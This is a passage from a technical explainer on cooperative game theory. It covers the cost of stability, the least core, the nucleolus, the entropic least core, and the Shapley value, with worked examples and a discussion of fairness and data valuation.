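If no outside party will pay the subsidy, the players can finance it themselves. *On extensions of the core and the anticore of transferable utility games* describes a proposal by Camelia Bejan and Juan Camilo Gómez (2009) to pay for it by taxing individual players. Any player can be taxed, so the three firms could each pay 5, which gives (50, 40, 30), or A could pay all 15, which gives (40, 45, 35). Both allocations belong to what Bejan and Gómez call the extended core, the set of allocations that the smallest subsidy would be enough to stabilise. At (40, 45, 35), however, A and B are 15 short, as are A and C, while B and C are not short. The cost of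 stability is the total amount needed, and it does not determine how the players should divide that amount among themselves.

The calculation is useful even when the core is non-empty and the subsidy is 0. Zou and colleagues note that a government could tax the grand coalition by up to the difference between the total and the amount needed for stability without driving any group away. If the firms make 150 together, the government could take 15, or 10 per cent, provided pairs that leave do not pay the tax.

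### How the subsidy and the least-core value are related

Although neither number determines the other, each limits how large the other can be. Suppose that the core is empty, so that both are positive. Starting from a least-core allocation, pay every player an additional ε*. Each coalition has at least one member and so gains at least ε*, which covers its shortfall. This costs nε*, and therefore

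cost of stability ≤ nε*.

For the other direction, start from stable payments that add up to v(N) + Δ, where Δ is the cost of stability, and take Δ/n from each player. The payments now add up to v(N). A proper coalition has at most n − 1 members, so it loses at most (n − 1)Δ/n, and its shortfall is no larger than this. Therefore

ε* ≤ ((n − 1)/n) × cost of stability.

The second inequality holds with equality for the three firms, since 10 = ⅔ × 15. It also holds with equality for the treasure expedition, in which a coalition's value is the number of pairs it can form. When the number of members n is odd and at least three, the expedition needs a subsidy of only ½ to pay everyone ½. If the treasure is divided equally, the groups that leave out one person have the largest shortfall, (n − 1)/(2n), so ε* is at most this amount. Giving each of these groups a weight of 1/n in the dual program shows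 that ε* is also at least this amount. For nine people, ε* is 4/9, the subsidy is ½ and the loss per member is 1/18. As the expedition grows, the loss per member shrinks towards zero while ε* rises towards ½. Whether a large expedition is nearly stable therefore depends on whether the cost of leaving applies to each person or only to the group as a whole.

The first inequality holds with equality when every coalition, from a single player to the grand coalition, can make exactly 1. Each player then needs to receive 1, which requires a subsidy of n − 1. Without it, an equal split leaves each player only (n − 1)/n short. This game is unusual because the players gain nothing by working together.

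Bachrach and colleagues proved in 2018 that the subsidy is at most √n × ε* if the game is superadditive. They write the subsidy as Σ μ_S v(S) − v(N) for some optimal system of balanced weights μ_S. By the formula for ε*, this is at most ε* times the total of the weights, so it remains to show that the total is at most √n.

If two coalitions with positive weight have no member in common, we can move an equal amount of weight from both to their union. The weights stay balanced, and by superadditivity the total weighted value does not fall. (The union is never N, because weight on N contributes only v(N) and would lower the optimum.) In this way we can find optimal weights for which every two coalitions with positive weight overlap. If one of these coalitions has at most √n members, every other contains at least one of those members. The weights of the coalitions containing any given member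 add up to 1, so the total weight is at most √n. If all of the coalitions have more than √n members, the total weight is less than √n, because the weights multiplied by the sizes of their coalitions add up to n.

Some games come close to this limit. One example has seven players and seven winning groups of three, arranged so that each player is in three of the groups and any two groups share exactly one player. A coalition wins a prize of 1 if it contains a winning group. For every group to receive at least 1, the players must get at least ⅓ each on average, or 7/3 in total, so the subsidy is 4/3. An equal split of the prize leaves each winning group 4/7 short. No split can make the largest shortfall smaller, because the groups, weighted equally, receive 3/7 on average under any split. So ε* is 4/7, and the subsidy is 7/3 times ε*, compared with a limit of √7, or about 2.65.

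The two measures are closer in ordinary majority voting. With 101 equal voters, a majority of 51 receives 51/101 of the prize under an equal split, so ε* is 50/101, and an authority that can punish any breakaway majority needs a credible threat of a penalty of about half the prize. If the authority can only reward unity, it has to pay each voter 1/51, or 101/51 in total, which means adding almost a whole second prize.

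### Which measure to use

The choice depends mainly on the kind of cost that leaving would impose. The least core suits a fixed charge for any breakaway group, such as a licence fee or the cost of drawing up a new contract. The per-member version suits costs that each departing person bears, such as moving or retraining, and the proportional version suits a percentage tax or a loss of efficiency that grows with the size of the business. If a sponsor can pay the players to stay but cannot make leaving costly, the relevant figure is the cost of stability.

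The proportional version is more sensitive than the others to the baseline from which an analyst measures value. Suppose each of the three firms also has an income of 100, whether or not it works with the others. The conflict between them is unchanged, as are ε* (10), the loss per member (5) and the subsidy (15). But the pairs can now make 300, 290 and 280, and the grand coalition 420, so θ rises from 8/9 to 28/29. The game looks much more stable only because the percentage now also applies to income that was never in dispute.

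A sponsor can also combine penalties and subsidies. Zou and colleagues describe earlier research on a function that gives the smallest subsidy needed for each penalty on leaving. If a pair of firms must pay a penalty z to leave, the constraints on the pairs require a total of at least 135 − 1.5z, so the subsidy is 15 − 1.5z for penalties between 0 and 10. For example, a penalty of 4 requires a subsidy of 9. At a penalty of 10, the least-core value, the firms need no subsidy.

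## Choosing one allocation from the least core

The least core of the three-firm game contains only (50, 40, 30), so the firms have nothing left to decide. In other games, the least core contains a wide range of allocations. Suppose A owns a painting worth 20 to A and 100 to B, and C has no use for it. Then v(A) = 20, v(AB) = 100, v(AC) = 20 and v(N) = 100, and every other coalition has value 0.

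If A and B together may be at most ε short, C can get at most ε. If C alone may be at most ε short, C must get at least −ε. So ε cannot be below 0, and at ε* = 0 C gets exactly 0. The remaining constraints require only that A gets at least 20 and B at least 0. A may receive anything from 20 to 100, so B may buy the painting at any price in that range.

The least core is this large only because C is in the game, even though C contributes nothing. Without C, it would be the single allocation (60, 40), which gives A and B each 40 more than they could make alone. Adding C raises ε* from −40 to 0, because anything C receives above zero has to come out of what A and B make together. At ε* = 0, every price from 20 to 100 gives an allocation in the least core.

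A program that solves for the least core usually returns a corner of the set, here (20, 80, 0) or (100, 0, 0), and which one depends on the details of the algorithm. To avoid this dependence, an analyst needs a rule, which Kera and colleagues call a selector, for picking one allocation. Of the two most common rules, the minimum-norm rule sets the price of the painting at 50, and the nucleolus sets it at 60.

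### The nucleolus

Membership in the least core depends only on an allocation's largest shortfall, while the nucleolus, which Schmeidler (1969) introduced in *The nucleolus of a characteristic function game*, takes all the shortfalls into account. Each allocation has a list of the proper coalitions' shortfalls, ordered from largest to smallest. One allocation ranks above another if it has the smaller entry at the first place where their lists differ. The nucleolus is the allocation that ranks above every other.

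At a price of 50, the list for the painting is 0, 0, −30, −30, −50, −50. At 60 it is 0, 0, −40, −40, −40, −40. The lists first differ in the third place, where the entry at 60 is smaller, so 60 is the better price regardless of the later entries.

Schmeidler's definition of the nucleolus considers only allocations that pay each player at least what that player makes alone. Dropping this requirement gives the prenucleolus. The nucleolus and prenucleolus are the same whenever the core is non-empty, but otherwise they can differ. Suppose A makes 1 alone, B and C make 1 together, all three make 1, and every other coalition makes 0. The requirement leaves only (1, 0, 0), which gives B and C together 1 less than they can make. The prenucleolus is (½, ¼, ¼), which leaves no coalition more than ½ short. The prenucleolus is always in the least core, but Schmeidler's nucleolus may not be, as this example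 shows. Kera and colleagues drop the requirement but keep the name "nucleolus", and the methods below are also easiest to state without it.

A sequence of linear programs finds the nucleolus. The first is the program for the least core. Some coalitions then receive the same total at every allocation in the least core, so nothing more can be done for them. The second program sets these fixed coalitions aside and makes the largest shortfall among the others as small as possible:

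minimise ε
subject to x being in the least core, and x(S) ≥ v(S) − ε for every coalition S that is not yet fixed.

Each round fixes the payoffs of more coalitions, and the process repeats until only one allocation remains. For the painting, the first round fixes C's payoff at 0 and the combined payoff of A and B at 100. In the second round, A must get at least 20 − ε and B at least −ε. Since they share 100, ε can fall to −40, where A gets 60 and B gets 40.

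Each round fixes the payment of at least one new coalition. If every unfixed coalition had a shortfall below ε at some optimal allocation, the average of these allocations would leave all the unfixed coalitions below ε at once, so ε would not be the minimum. At least one of them must therefore have a shortfall of exactly ε at every optimal allocation. Its payment could vary before the round but no longer can, so the set of remaining allocations loses at least one dimension. The set of all allocations has n − 1 dimensions because the total is given, so a single point remains after at most n − 1 rounds. The nucleolus is therefore unique. *Flow Games with Public Arcs* uses the same argument with the slightly looser limit of n rounds.

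The fixing step is easy to get wrong. If a solver returns (20, 80, 0) in the first round, A has a shortfall of 0, equal to ε*. An analyst who fixes every coalition that reaches the maximum at this one solution will fix A at 20 and wrongly conclude that the nucleolus is (20, 80, 0). *Common mistakes in computing the nucleolus* (Guajardo and Jörnsten, 2015) examines five incorrect calculations from published articles and traces such errors mainly to overlooking that a linear program can have several optimal solutions, and to neglecting duality.

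There are several correct ways to do this step. One is to fix the coalitions with a positive weight in an optimal solution of the dual program, since their payments cannot vary, just as in the least core. Kera and colleagues test each coalition separately by finding its smallest shortfall over the optimal set. *Computing the nucleolus of weighted voting games* (2008) chooses a solution in the interior of the optimal set, where the only coalitions with the maximum shortfall are those that have it throughout the set.

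Computing the nucleolus takes few rounds, but the linear program in each round can have a constraint for almost every coalition, as Meinhardt (2025) notes in *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Computing the Nucleolus*. A single linear program can also compute it, but needs about 4ⁿ constraints for n players, or roughly a million for ten players. Faster methods exist for some games with special structure.

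### Checking a proposed nucleolus

Sometimes symmetry or experience suggests what the nucleolus should be, and it only remains to check the guess. Elon Kohlberg published a test for this in 1971. Choose any number t and collect all the proper coalitions whose shortfall is at least t. The allocation passes at t if this collection is empty, or if some system of balanced weights gives a positive weight to every coalition in it and to no others. An allocation is the nucleolus exactly when it passes at every t. (If players must get at least what they make alone, the weights may also include players who are paid exactly that.)

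The test works because balanced weights rule out improvements. Suppose the players transfer money among themselves, so that coalition S gains y(S) and the players' changes add up to 0. With balanced weights, the weighted sum of the gains y(S) is also 0, so if no coalition in the collection loses, none can gain. Without such weights, some transfer helps at least one coalition in the collection and hurts none. If that transfer is small enough, it improves the list of shortfalls.

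At a price of 50, the coalitions with a shortfall of at least −30 are C, AB, A and AC. B belongs only to AB, so AB needs a weight of 1. Because A also belongs to AB, no weight is left for A alone or for AC, and the price of 50 fails the test. A higher price would be an improvement, because A and AC, the coalitions left without weight, would receive more while AB and C would receive no less.

*Simplifying the Kohlberg Criterion on the Nucleolus* (Nguyen, 2016) gives an example in which the grand coalition can give every smaller coalition more than it could make by itself. Three entrepreneurs, A, B and C, make 1 each alone, 7 as AB, 4 as AC, 5 as BC and 12 together. The least core is the line segment from (5, 4, 3) to (3, 6, 3), and the nucleolus is its midpoint, (4, 5, 3).

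| Shortfall at (4, 5, 3) | Coalitions | Weights for all coalitions down to this level |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | AB, C | 1 on each |
| −3 | A, AC, BC | ½ on AB and BC, ¼ on A, C and AC |
| −4 | B | ⅓ on every coalition |

The test may have to examine as many as 2ⁿ − 2 levels, because each coalition can have a different shortfall. Nguyen reduced the number of checks to at most n − 1 by skipping coalitions whose payments are already fixed. Once a collection has passed, the payments to its coalitions cannot change without making one of them worse off. This also fixes the payment to any coalition whose total can be calculated from theirs by addition and subtraction.

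Benedek, Fliege and Nguyen (2020), in *Finding and verifying the nucleolus of cooperative games*, turned the test of whether an allocation is the nucleolus into a method for finding it. When an allocation fails the test, the failed check gives a transfer that improves the allocation, and the search moves in that direction. They say Kohlberg's original test is practical only up to about 15 to 20 players.

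### The minimum-norm rule

The minimum-norm rule picks the least-core allocation with the smallest sum of squared payments, x₁² + … + xₙ². Because the total is fixed, this is also the allocation closest to an equal split. Yan and Procaccia (2021) called the rule the "egalitarian least core" in *If You Like Shapley Then You'll Love the Core* and used it to compare the least core with the Shapley value in machine learning. Most later work in that field has followed them.

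Choosing the least-core allocation with the smallest sum of squared payments treats interchangeable players equally. If two such players received different amounts, swapping their payments would give another least-core allocation. The average of the two allocations would also be in the least core and would have a smaller sum of squares, so the original could not have had the smallest.

Yan and Procaccia note that the rule satisfies three of the four axioms that characterise the Shapley value: the payments add up to v(N), interchangeable players get the same payment, and a player who never adds anything gets 0. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved several more properties in *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*. A player who never lowers a coalition's value gets at least 0, and one who never raises it gets at most 0. If a new player adds the same amount c to every coalition,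 that player gets c and nobody else's payment changes. Adding a constant to the value of every coalition, including the empty one, doesn't change the payments.

The missing axiom is linearity, which requires the payments in the sum of two games to equal the sum of the payments in each. The minimum-norm rule violates it in the painting example. That game is the sum of one in which A owns something worth 20 and another in which A and B gain 80 by trading. The rule gives (20, 0, 0) in the first and (40, 40, 0) in the second, a total of (60, 40, 0), but it gives (50, 50, 0) in the combined game. The price falls from 60 to 50 only because the combined game includes the 20 that A had from the start.

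The nucleolus gives a price of 60 either way. Adding a fixed amount to the value of every coalition that contains a given player raises that player's payment by the same amount and leaves all the shortfalls unchanged. But the nucleolus is not linear in general either. Suppose that in one game A and B together make 1, with or without C, and in another only all three together make 1. The two nucleoli are (½, ½, 0) and (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), which add up to (⅚, ⅚, ⅓). If each coalition's values in the two games are added to form a single game, its nucleolus is (¾, ¾, ½).

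Machine learning researchers often defend linearity by defining one game for each test example and adding up the scores. Yan and Procaccia answer that researchers could instead define a single game on the whole test set. They also point out that a weaker form of linearity survives: if one allocation leaves no coalition more than ε₁ short in the first game and another leaves none more than ε₂ short in the second, their sum leaves none more than ε₁ + ε₂ short in the combined game. Defining a single game works when there is a natural overall game, but it does not help with the painting, where the analyst has to decide whether to count A's original 20.

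Li and colleagues' result about new players also depends on how one defines the least core. Their linear program includes the empty coalition, so the least core is the whole core whenever the core is non-empty. For A and B without C, the rule then selects a price of 50 from the full range, and the price stays at 50 when C arrives. If the definition covers only proper coalitions, the least core for A and B is (60, 40), and the arrival of C, who adds nothing, moves the price from 60 to 50. Including the empty coalition also has a drawback. When the three firms make 150, each of them gets 50, so A and B together receive exactly what they could make without C, although (60, 50, 40) would have given every pair a margin of 10.

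The usual way to compute the minimum-norm allocation is to find ε* first and then minimise the sum of squares over the least core. Li and colleagues proved that it can also be approximated by solving a single problem, which is to minimise ε + η(x₁² + … + xₙ²) under the usual constraints, with η > 0. The solution approaches the minimum-norm allocation as η approaches 0.

### The entropic least core

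Kera and colleagues proposed a different smoothing, which leads to the nucleolus. Their entropic least core replaces the largest shortfall with

F(x) = η log Σ exp((v(S) − x(S))/η),

where the sum is over all proper coalitions and η > 0 is a parameter called the temperature. They then choose the allocation that minimises F. There is exactly one for each η.

The sum is at least as large as its largest term and at most M times as large, where M = 2ⁿ − 2 is the number of proper coalitions. Taking logarithms shows that F lies between the largest shortfall and the largest shortfall plus η log M. At a least-core allocation, F is therefore at most ε* + η log M. F is no larger at its minimiser, so the largest shortfall there exceeds ε* by at most η log M. Each added player roughly doubles M but increases log M by only about log 2. For 16 players and η = 0.002, the excess is at most about 0.022.

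As η approaches 0, the allocation converges to the nucleolus. At low temperatures, a coalition with a slightly larger shortfall contributes far more to the sum, so minimising the sum reduces the largest shortfalls first. When these cannot be reduced further, it reduces the next largest. For the painting, the sum is 2 + 2e^(−30/η) + 2e^(−50/η) at a price of 50 and 2 + 4e^(−40/η) at a price of 60. The second sum is smaller at every temperature, and the minimiser in this game is always (60, 40, 0).

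F is smooth, so gradient descent can minimise it without solving any linear program. At each step, the algorithm gives every coalition a probability proportional to exp((v(S) − x(S))/η), so that the most underpaid coalitions are the most likely. It then raises the payments of players who are more likely than average to belong to a coalition drawn with these probabilities, and lowers the other players' payments to keep the total fixed. Kera and colleagues repeat this at nine temperatures η from 1 down to 0.002, each time starting from the previous result.

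In their tests, this was much faster than solving for the nucleolus by successive linear programs. With 13 players it took 1.1 seconds instead of 45. With 16 players it took 5.4 seconds, while the 15 nucleolus runs that finished took an average of 2,151 seconds. Another 15 nucleolus runs reached the one-hour limit. The linear programs are designed to find the exact nucleolus, so the two methods were not compared at equal accuracy. But with 16 players the median distance between the two allocations was 0.009, and the largest shortfall exceeded ε* by about 0.001.

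The method still has to evaluate every coalition. With 24 players, and so almost 17 million coalitions, it did not finish within ten minutes on an ordinary processor, though it did finish on a graphics processor. Its speed advantage is mainly over the exact nucleolus. In another set of games with 16 players, it and the minimum-norm rule each took about half a second.

### A game with harmful players

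Kera and colleagues wanted a rule to identify what they call contextual distractors, players who help a little in most coalitions but do great damage in a few valuable ones. In their six-player example, four useful players add 6, 8, 12 and 14 to any coalition they join, and two distractors add 5 each. A coalition also earns a bonus of 60 if it includes all four useful players and neither distractor. The useful players can therefore make 100 by themselves, while all six together make only 50.

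| Player | Ordinary contribution | Shapley value | Least core, solver's choice | Least core, minimum norm | Nucleolus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful 1 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 17.5 | 13.5 |
| Useful 2 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 17.5 | 15.5 |
| Useful 3 | 12 | 13 | 12 | 17.5 | 19.5 |
| Useful 4 | 14 | 15 | 44 | 17.5 | 21.5 |
| Distractor 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 | −10 | −10 |
| Distractor 2 | 5 | 3 | −25 | −10 | −10 |
| Largest shortfall | | 56 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

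The Shapley value gives both distractors positive credit. A distractor destroys the bonus only when it joins fifth, right after the four useful players, which happens in one of every 30 orders. Its average contribution is therefore 5 − 60/30 = 3.

The four useful players can make 100 on their own and the two distractors can make 10, which together is 60 more than the 50 that all six have to share. The larger of the two groups' shortfalls is smallest when both are 30, so every least-core allocation gives the useful players 70 in total and the distractors −20. The division within each group depends on the selection rule. The solver's choice makes one distractor look helpful and gives the fourth useful player more than three times that player's ordinary contribution. The minimum-norm rule identifies both distractors but gives all the useful players the same amount, even though one adds more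 than twice as much as another. The nucleolus gives each useful player their ordinary contribution plus 7.5, which preserves the differences between them. The entropic least core gives the same allocation as the nucleolus, to the precision of the table.

The choice of selector made much less difference when Kera and colleagues used the payments to rank training data. They removed the highest-ranked data points first, so a better ranking would make the model's accuracy fall faster. Average accuracy over removals of up to 35 per cent of the data was less than half a percentage point lower under the entropic least core than under the minimum-norm rule on one data set, and the two differed by less than a tenth of a point on the other.

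### Why sampling hides harmful players

With many players, analysts usually compute the least core from a random sample of coalitions. In the six-player game, only the coalition of exactly the four useful players earns the bonus. If the sample contains every proper coalition except this one, the value of each sampled coalition is the sum of its members' ordinary contributions. The least core is then (6, 8, 12, 14, 5, 5), and both distractors receive positive credit. The useful players still look useful because many coalitions reflect their contributions. A random sample of 10 per cent has a 90 per cent chance of missing the coalition that earns the bonus.

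Kera and colleagues found the same pattern in 60 larger games with 10 or 14 players. They scored each method by how well its payments separated the distractors from the other players, with 1 for a perfect ranking. With all the coalitions, the minimum-norm rule and the entropic least core both scored 1. With a 10 per cent sample of coalitions, they scored 0.88 and 0.86 respectively, but both still scored 0.98 for identifying useful players. The entropic least core remained much better at ordering the distractors by the harm they did, getting 84 per cent of pairs right compared with 51 per cent for the minimum-norm rule.

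The loss was greatest when the fewest coalitions earned the bonus. In a separate set of 14-player games, the bonus again required all the useful players and no distractor. Sampling 10 per cent of the coalitions reduced the minimum-norm rule's score for identifying distractors from 1 to 0.11, close to the lowest possible score. A better selection rule cannot fix this, because it can only choose among allocations that fit the sampled coalitions. Sampling is even less suited to the nucleolus, since Yan and Procaccia proved that approximating it can require exponentially many sampled coalitions.

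## Whether a least-core allocation is fair

The only least-core division of the three firms' 120, (50, 40, 30), leaves every pair 10 short of what it could make on its own. Whether this is fair depends on what fairness requires. The least core makes the largest shortfall of any group as small as possible. The Shapley value instead gives each player its average contribution, which would divide the 120 as (45, 40, 35).

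| Coalition | Makes alone | Gets in the least core | Shortfall | Gets from the Shapley value | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 100 | 90 | 10 | 85 | 15 |
| AC | 90 | 80 | 10 | 80 | 10 |
| BC | 80 | 70 | 10 | 75 | 5 |

The Shapley value gives A 5 less and C 5 more than the least core does. As a result, the most productive pair, A and B, has the largest shortfall.

### The Shapley value

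The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, gives each firm the average of what it adds when it joins, taken over all six possible orders of joining. A adds nothing in the two orders where it joins first, 100 when it joins B, 90 when it joins C, and 40 in the two orders where it joins last. Its average is (100 + 90 + 40 + 40)/6 = 45.

For any number of players, the payment to player i is

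φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)),

where the sum runs over every group S that does not contain i, including the empty group. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which the members of S, and nobody else, arrive before i.

Shapley proved that this is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the payments add up to v(N).
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every group that contains neither of them get the same payment.
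- Null player: a player who never adds anything gets 0.
- Additivity: if each coalition's value in one game is the sum of its values in two others, each player's payment is also the sum of that player's payments in those two.

The axioms allow only one division because any game is a sum of very simple ones. *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) explains this with Harsanyi dividends. The dividend of a coalition is its value minus the dividends of all the smaller coalitions inside it. For the three firms, the pairs have dividends of 100, 90 and 80, and the dividend of all three together is 120 − 270 = −150. Each dividend defines a separate game, in which a coalition earns the dividend if it contains all the players who generate it. Those players are interchangeable and everyone else is a null player, so the first three axioms require those who generate the dividend to split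 it equally. By additivity, a player's share of the original game is the sum of its shares in these simple games. A gets half of 100, half of 90 and a third of −150, which is 45.

The minimum-norm rule for choosing from the least core satisfies every axiom except additivity. Anyone who accepts the other three therefore has to decide whether additivity matters more than keeping the largest shortfall small.

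### Group claims and the incentive to stay

The Shapley value is an average, so it can leave a group far short of what it could make alone. De Clippel and Rozen (2020), in *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory*, say the core respects the property rights of groups as well as individuals. On this view, paying A and B only 85 takes 15 that they could have earned without C. Yan and Procaccia likewise call the least core a notion of group fairness. If the core is empty, every allocation takes something from some group, and the least core makes the largest loss as small as possible.

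This argument assumes that a group is entitled to whatever it could make alone. That assumption is reasonable if A and B would earn their 100 with their own workers and patents, but much weaker if they would earn it with a design that C paid for.

The other main argument for the least core concerns incentives. Harris, Prasad and Trockman (2026), in *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core*, study how to pay creators whose work a language model uses to produce an answer. They chose the least core over the Shapley value to give groups of creators as little reason as possible to withdraw. Gemp, Lanctot and colleagues (2024), in *Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling*, write that core payments may better reflect each player's "market value".

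But when the core is empty, the least core reduces the incentive to leave without removing it. A and B gain 10 by leaving under the least core, compared with 15 under the Shapley value. If leaving costs a pair less than 10, neither allocation is stable, and if it costs at least 15, both are. For these firms, the incentive argument therefore favours the least core only when leaving costs at least 10 but less than 15.

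### Bargaining power and replaceable players

Suppose A owns a left glove and B and C each own a right glove. A pair of gloves sells for 40, and a single glove is worthless. A and C can make the full 40 without B, so B gets nothing in any core allocation. C gets nothing for the same reason, and A takes all 40. The least core contains only this allocation, (40, 0, 0), even though A could not sell anything without a right glove. The Shapley value, which averages what each player adds over the six orders in which the players can join, is (26⅔, 6⅔, 6⅔). B adds 40 in only one of those orders, when A comes first and B second.

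Competition would produce the core allocation. If B asks for 10, C can offer to take 5, and they can go on undercutting each other until the price of a right glove reaches zero. But the core can also change greatly because of one spare glove, and it is hard to see why that should make so much difference to what is fair. With 100 left gloves and 101 right gloves, the owners of right gloves still get nothing, because all 100 pairs can be made without any one of them. With 100 of each, the core allows any division of the 40 between left and right, as long as every owner of a left glove gets the same amount.

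B and C could also agree to sell only together. A would then face a single seller, and the least core of this two-party game divides the money equally between A and the pair, so A gets 20 and B and C get 10 each. The original game does not reflect this possibility, because v(BC) measures what B and C can make alone, which is nothing, and not what they can prevent A from making.

The nucleolus has the same tendency. According to *Designing entry-monotone risk-sharing pools* (2026), a study of how people can share the gains from pooling risks, the nucleolus concentrates these gains on participants whom no subgroup can easily replace. The Shapley value divides them more evenly.

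A defender of the least core can reply that A's advantage reflects a real scarcity of left gloves, and that a high payment to their owners encourages people to make more. The Shapley value, like the least core, doesn't reward need or effort. If B spent a week knitting a glove and C found one in the street, both rules would pay B and C the same amount. To take need or effort into account, the players would have to adjust the values v(S) beforehand or transfer money afterwards.

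### Group size and coalitions that could never form

The least core treats a shortfall of 10 the same whether it falls on two people or on fifty, although each person loses 5 in the first case and only 0.2 in the second. If fairness is about individuals, the per-member version of the ε-core seems more appropriate. But if the players are towns, one member of a coalition may have a thousand inhabitants and another a million, so dividing by the number of members doesn't give the shortfall per person.

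Both the least core and the Shapley value can also give weight to coalitions that could never form. Suppose competition law forbids A and B from working together without C, so that v(AB) is 0 instead of 100. The least core then gives B exactly 15, A between 15 and 25, and C between 80 and 90. The Shapley value gives A 28⅓, B 23⅓, and C 68⅓. An analyst who ignored the law and used 100 would underpay C by at least 50 under the least core and by 33⅓ under the Shapley value. Correcting v(AB) before dividing the value avoids both errors.

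In larger games, an error in one coalition's value affects the Shapley value much less. With 20 players, the value of any one coalition of ten enters its members' payments with a weight of about one in 1.85 million, so an error of 100 changes each payment by less than 0.0001. The same error can determine the least core if it creates the largest shortfall. The Shapley value is therefore more robust to mistakes, but a group of ten with a genuine claim to an extra 100 would receive almost none of it.

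### When a larger total lowers a payment

Suppose D and any two of A, B and C make 10, all four make 12, and every other coalition makes nothing. The least core contains only (1, 1, 1, 9). If all four could make 14 and everything else stayed the same, it would contain only (2, 2, 2, 8), so D would receive 1 less even though the total had risen by 2.

A makes nothing alone, and the other three players make 10 without A. When the total is 12, A's payment and the amount the others get above 10 add up to 2. The least core makes the smaller of these two amounts as large as possible, so both are 1 and A gets 1. The same argument applies to B and to C, and D gets the remaining 9. Each extra unit in the total raises the payments to A, B and C by half a unit each, or one and a half units together, so D's payment falls by half a unit.

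Nimrod Megiddo showed in 1974 that a player's payment under the nucleolus can fall when the value of the grand coalition rises and the values of all other coalitions stay the same. In this game, the least core contains only one allocation, so any other rule for choosing from it would give the same result. A rule that can lower D's payment in this way gives D a reason to block improvements that would benefit the group as a whole.

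The problem comes from maximizing the smallest margin, not from the core. When the total is 14, the core contains (1, 1, 1, 11), which leaves D better off than before. The Shapley value divides any increase in v(N) equally among all the players. The per-member version of the nucleolus does too, because giving each of n players an extra t/n lowers every coalition's shortfall per member by the same amount.

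A more demanding condition, coalitional monotonicity, says that if one coalition's value rises and all the others stay the same, none of its members should receive less. H. Peyton Young proved in 1985 that with five or more players, no rule can satisfy this condition and always choose a core allocation when one exists. As de Clippel and Rozen note, Young used two games that each have a single core allocation. The following pair is enough to prove the result.

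| | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| CE | 3 | 3 |
| ABC | 3 | 3 |
| ACD | 9 | 9 |
| BDE | 9 | 9 |
| ABDE | 9 | 12 |
| All five players | 11 | 12 |
| Only core allocation (A, B, C, D, E) | (0, 1, 2, 7, 1) | (3, 0, 0, 6, 3) |

Any other coalition makes as much as the most valuable listed group it contains, or nothing if it contains none. Each player belongs to exactly three of the five smaller groups. In the first game, the values of these groups add up to 33, three times the 11 available, so every group must receive exactly its value. These five equations determine all five payments. The same reasoning works in the second game, where the values add up to 36.

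Only ABDE and the grand coalition have gained value. B and D belong to both, yet each receives 1 less. In each game, the least core equals the core, so every rule that chooses from the least core fails in the same way.

The Shapley value is always coalitionally monotonic, because raising v(S) increases the average contribution of every member of S. Young also proved that it is the only efficient and symmetric rule under which a player's payment depends only on that player's own contributions and does not fall unless at least one of those contributions falls. This is a strong argument for the Shapley value if one thinks a rule should never penalise people for becoming more productive. The drawback is that the rule must sometimes choose an allocation outside the core even when the core is not empty.

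### When the two standards agree

In some games the Shapley value is in the least core, so a single allocation meets both standards. This always happens when players affect each other's contributions only in pairs. In such a game, each player i adds a fixed amount w_i to any coalition, and each pair of players i and j in the coalition adds a further amount w_ij, which may be negative:

v(S) = Σ_{i∈S} w_i + Σ_{{i,j}⊆S} w_ij.

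Delbianco and Tohmé proved that the Shapley value of every such game is also its prenucleolus.

The proof starts from the dividends. The Shapley value gives each player their own w_i and half of every w_ij that involves them:

φ_i = w_i + ½ Σ_{j≠i} w_ij.

For a proper coalition S, let c(S) be the sum of w_ij over all pairs with one player inside S and one outside. Now add up the Shapley payments to the members of S. Each w_ij between two members appears twice at half its value, so it counts in full. Each w_ij that crosses the boundary of S appears only once, so it counts as half. Therefore

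φ(S) = v(S) + ½c(S),

and the shortfall of S is −½c(S). The players outside S form a coalition with the same boundary, so that coalition has the same shortfall.

For any number t, consider the collection of all proper coalitions with a shortfall of at least t. If the collection contains S, it also contains the coalition of everyone outside S, so a nonempty collection consists of q complementary pairs. Suppose each coalition in it has a weight of 1/q. Each player belongs to exactly one coalition in each pair, so the weights of the coalitions containing that player add up to 1. The weights are therefore balanced for every t that gives a nonempty collection, and by Kohlberg's test the Shapley value is the prenucleolus.

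The three firms would fit this pattern if they made 270 together, the sum of what the pairs make. Each pair's value would then be its w_ij. The Shapley value would be (95, 90, 85), and the shortfall would be −95 for both A and BC, −90 for both B and AC, and −85 for both C and AB. At the actual total of 120, the three firms together have a dividend of −150, so the game does not fit the pattern, and the two standards disagree.

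Any two-player game has only pairwise interactions, so both standards split the gain from working together equally. The result does not guarantee that the core is non-empty. Because the Shapley value minimizes the largest shortfall in a game with only pairwise interactions, the core of such a game is empty exactly when c(S) is negative for some coalition S.

The Shapley value of a convex game is always in the core, but it may not be in the least core. If the three firms make 210 together, the game is convex and the least core contains only (80, 70, 60), which gives every pair 50 more than it could make alone. The Shapley value is (75, 70, 65), which gives A and B only 45 more.

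The Shapley value of a convex game can also differ from the minimum-norm allocation, contrary to Yan and Procaccia's remark that the two coincide. At a total of 270 the game is still convex, and in the least core C gets 85 and A gets anything from 90 to 100. The minimum-norm allocation is (92.5, 92.5, 85), while the Shapley value is (95, 90, 85). If the definition of the least core includes the empty coalition, the least core is the whole core, and the minimum-norm allocation gives each firm 90.

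### How people divide joint gains

De Clippel and Rozen ran three experiments in which people divided money among three recipients. The deciders received a fixed fee, so they had nothing to gain from any particular division. In the first experiment, the recipients earned "baskets" of objects in a quiz, and 89 deciders saw how much each pair of recipients, and all three together, could make by combining their baskets. In the second, with 112 deciders, the recipients were given the same baskets at random. In both, one randomly chosen decision determined what the recipients took home. In the third, 85 people divided fees among three imaginary musicians who could perform as duos or as a trio.

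One of the seven games had the same values as the glove market above. The table gives the average divisions of $40, with the musicians' amounts divided by ten.

| Division of $40 | Recipient in A's position | Recipient in B's position | Recipient in C's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least core | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 26.67 | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| Equal split | 13.33 | 13.33 | 13.33 |
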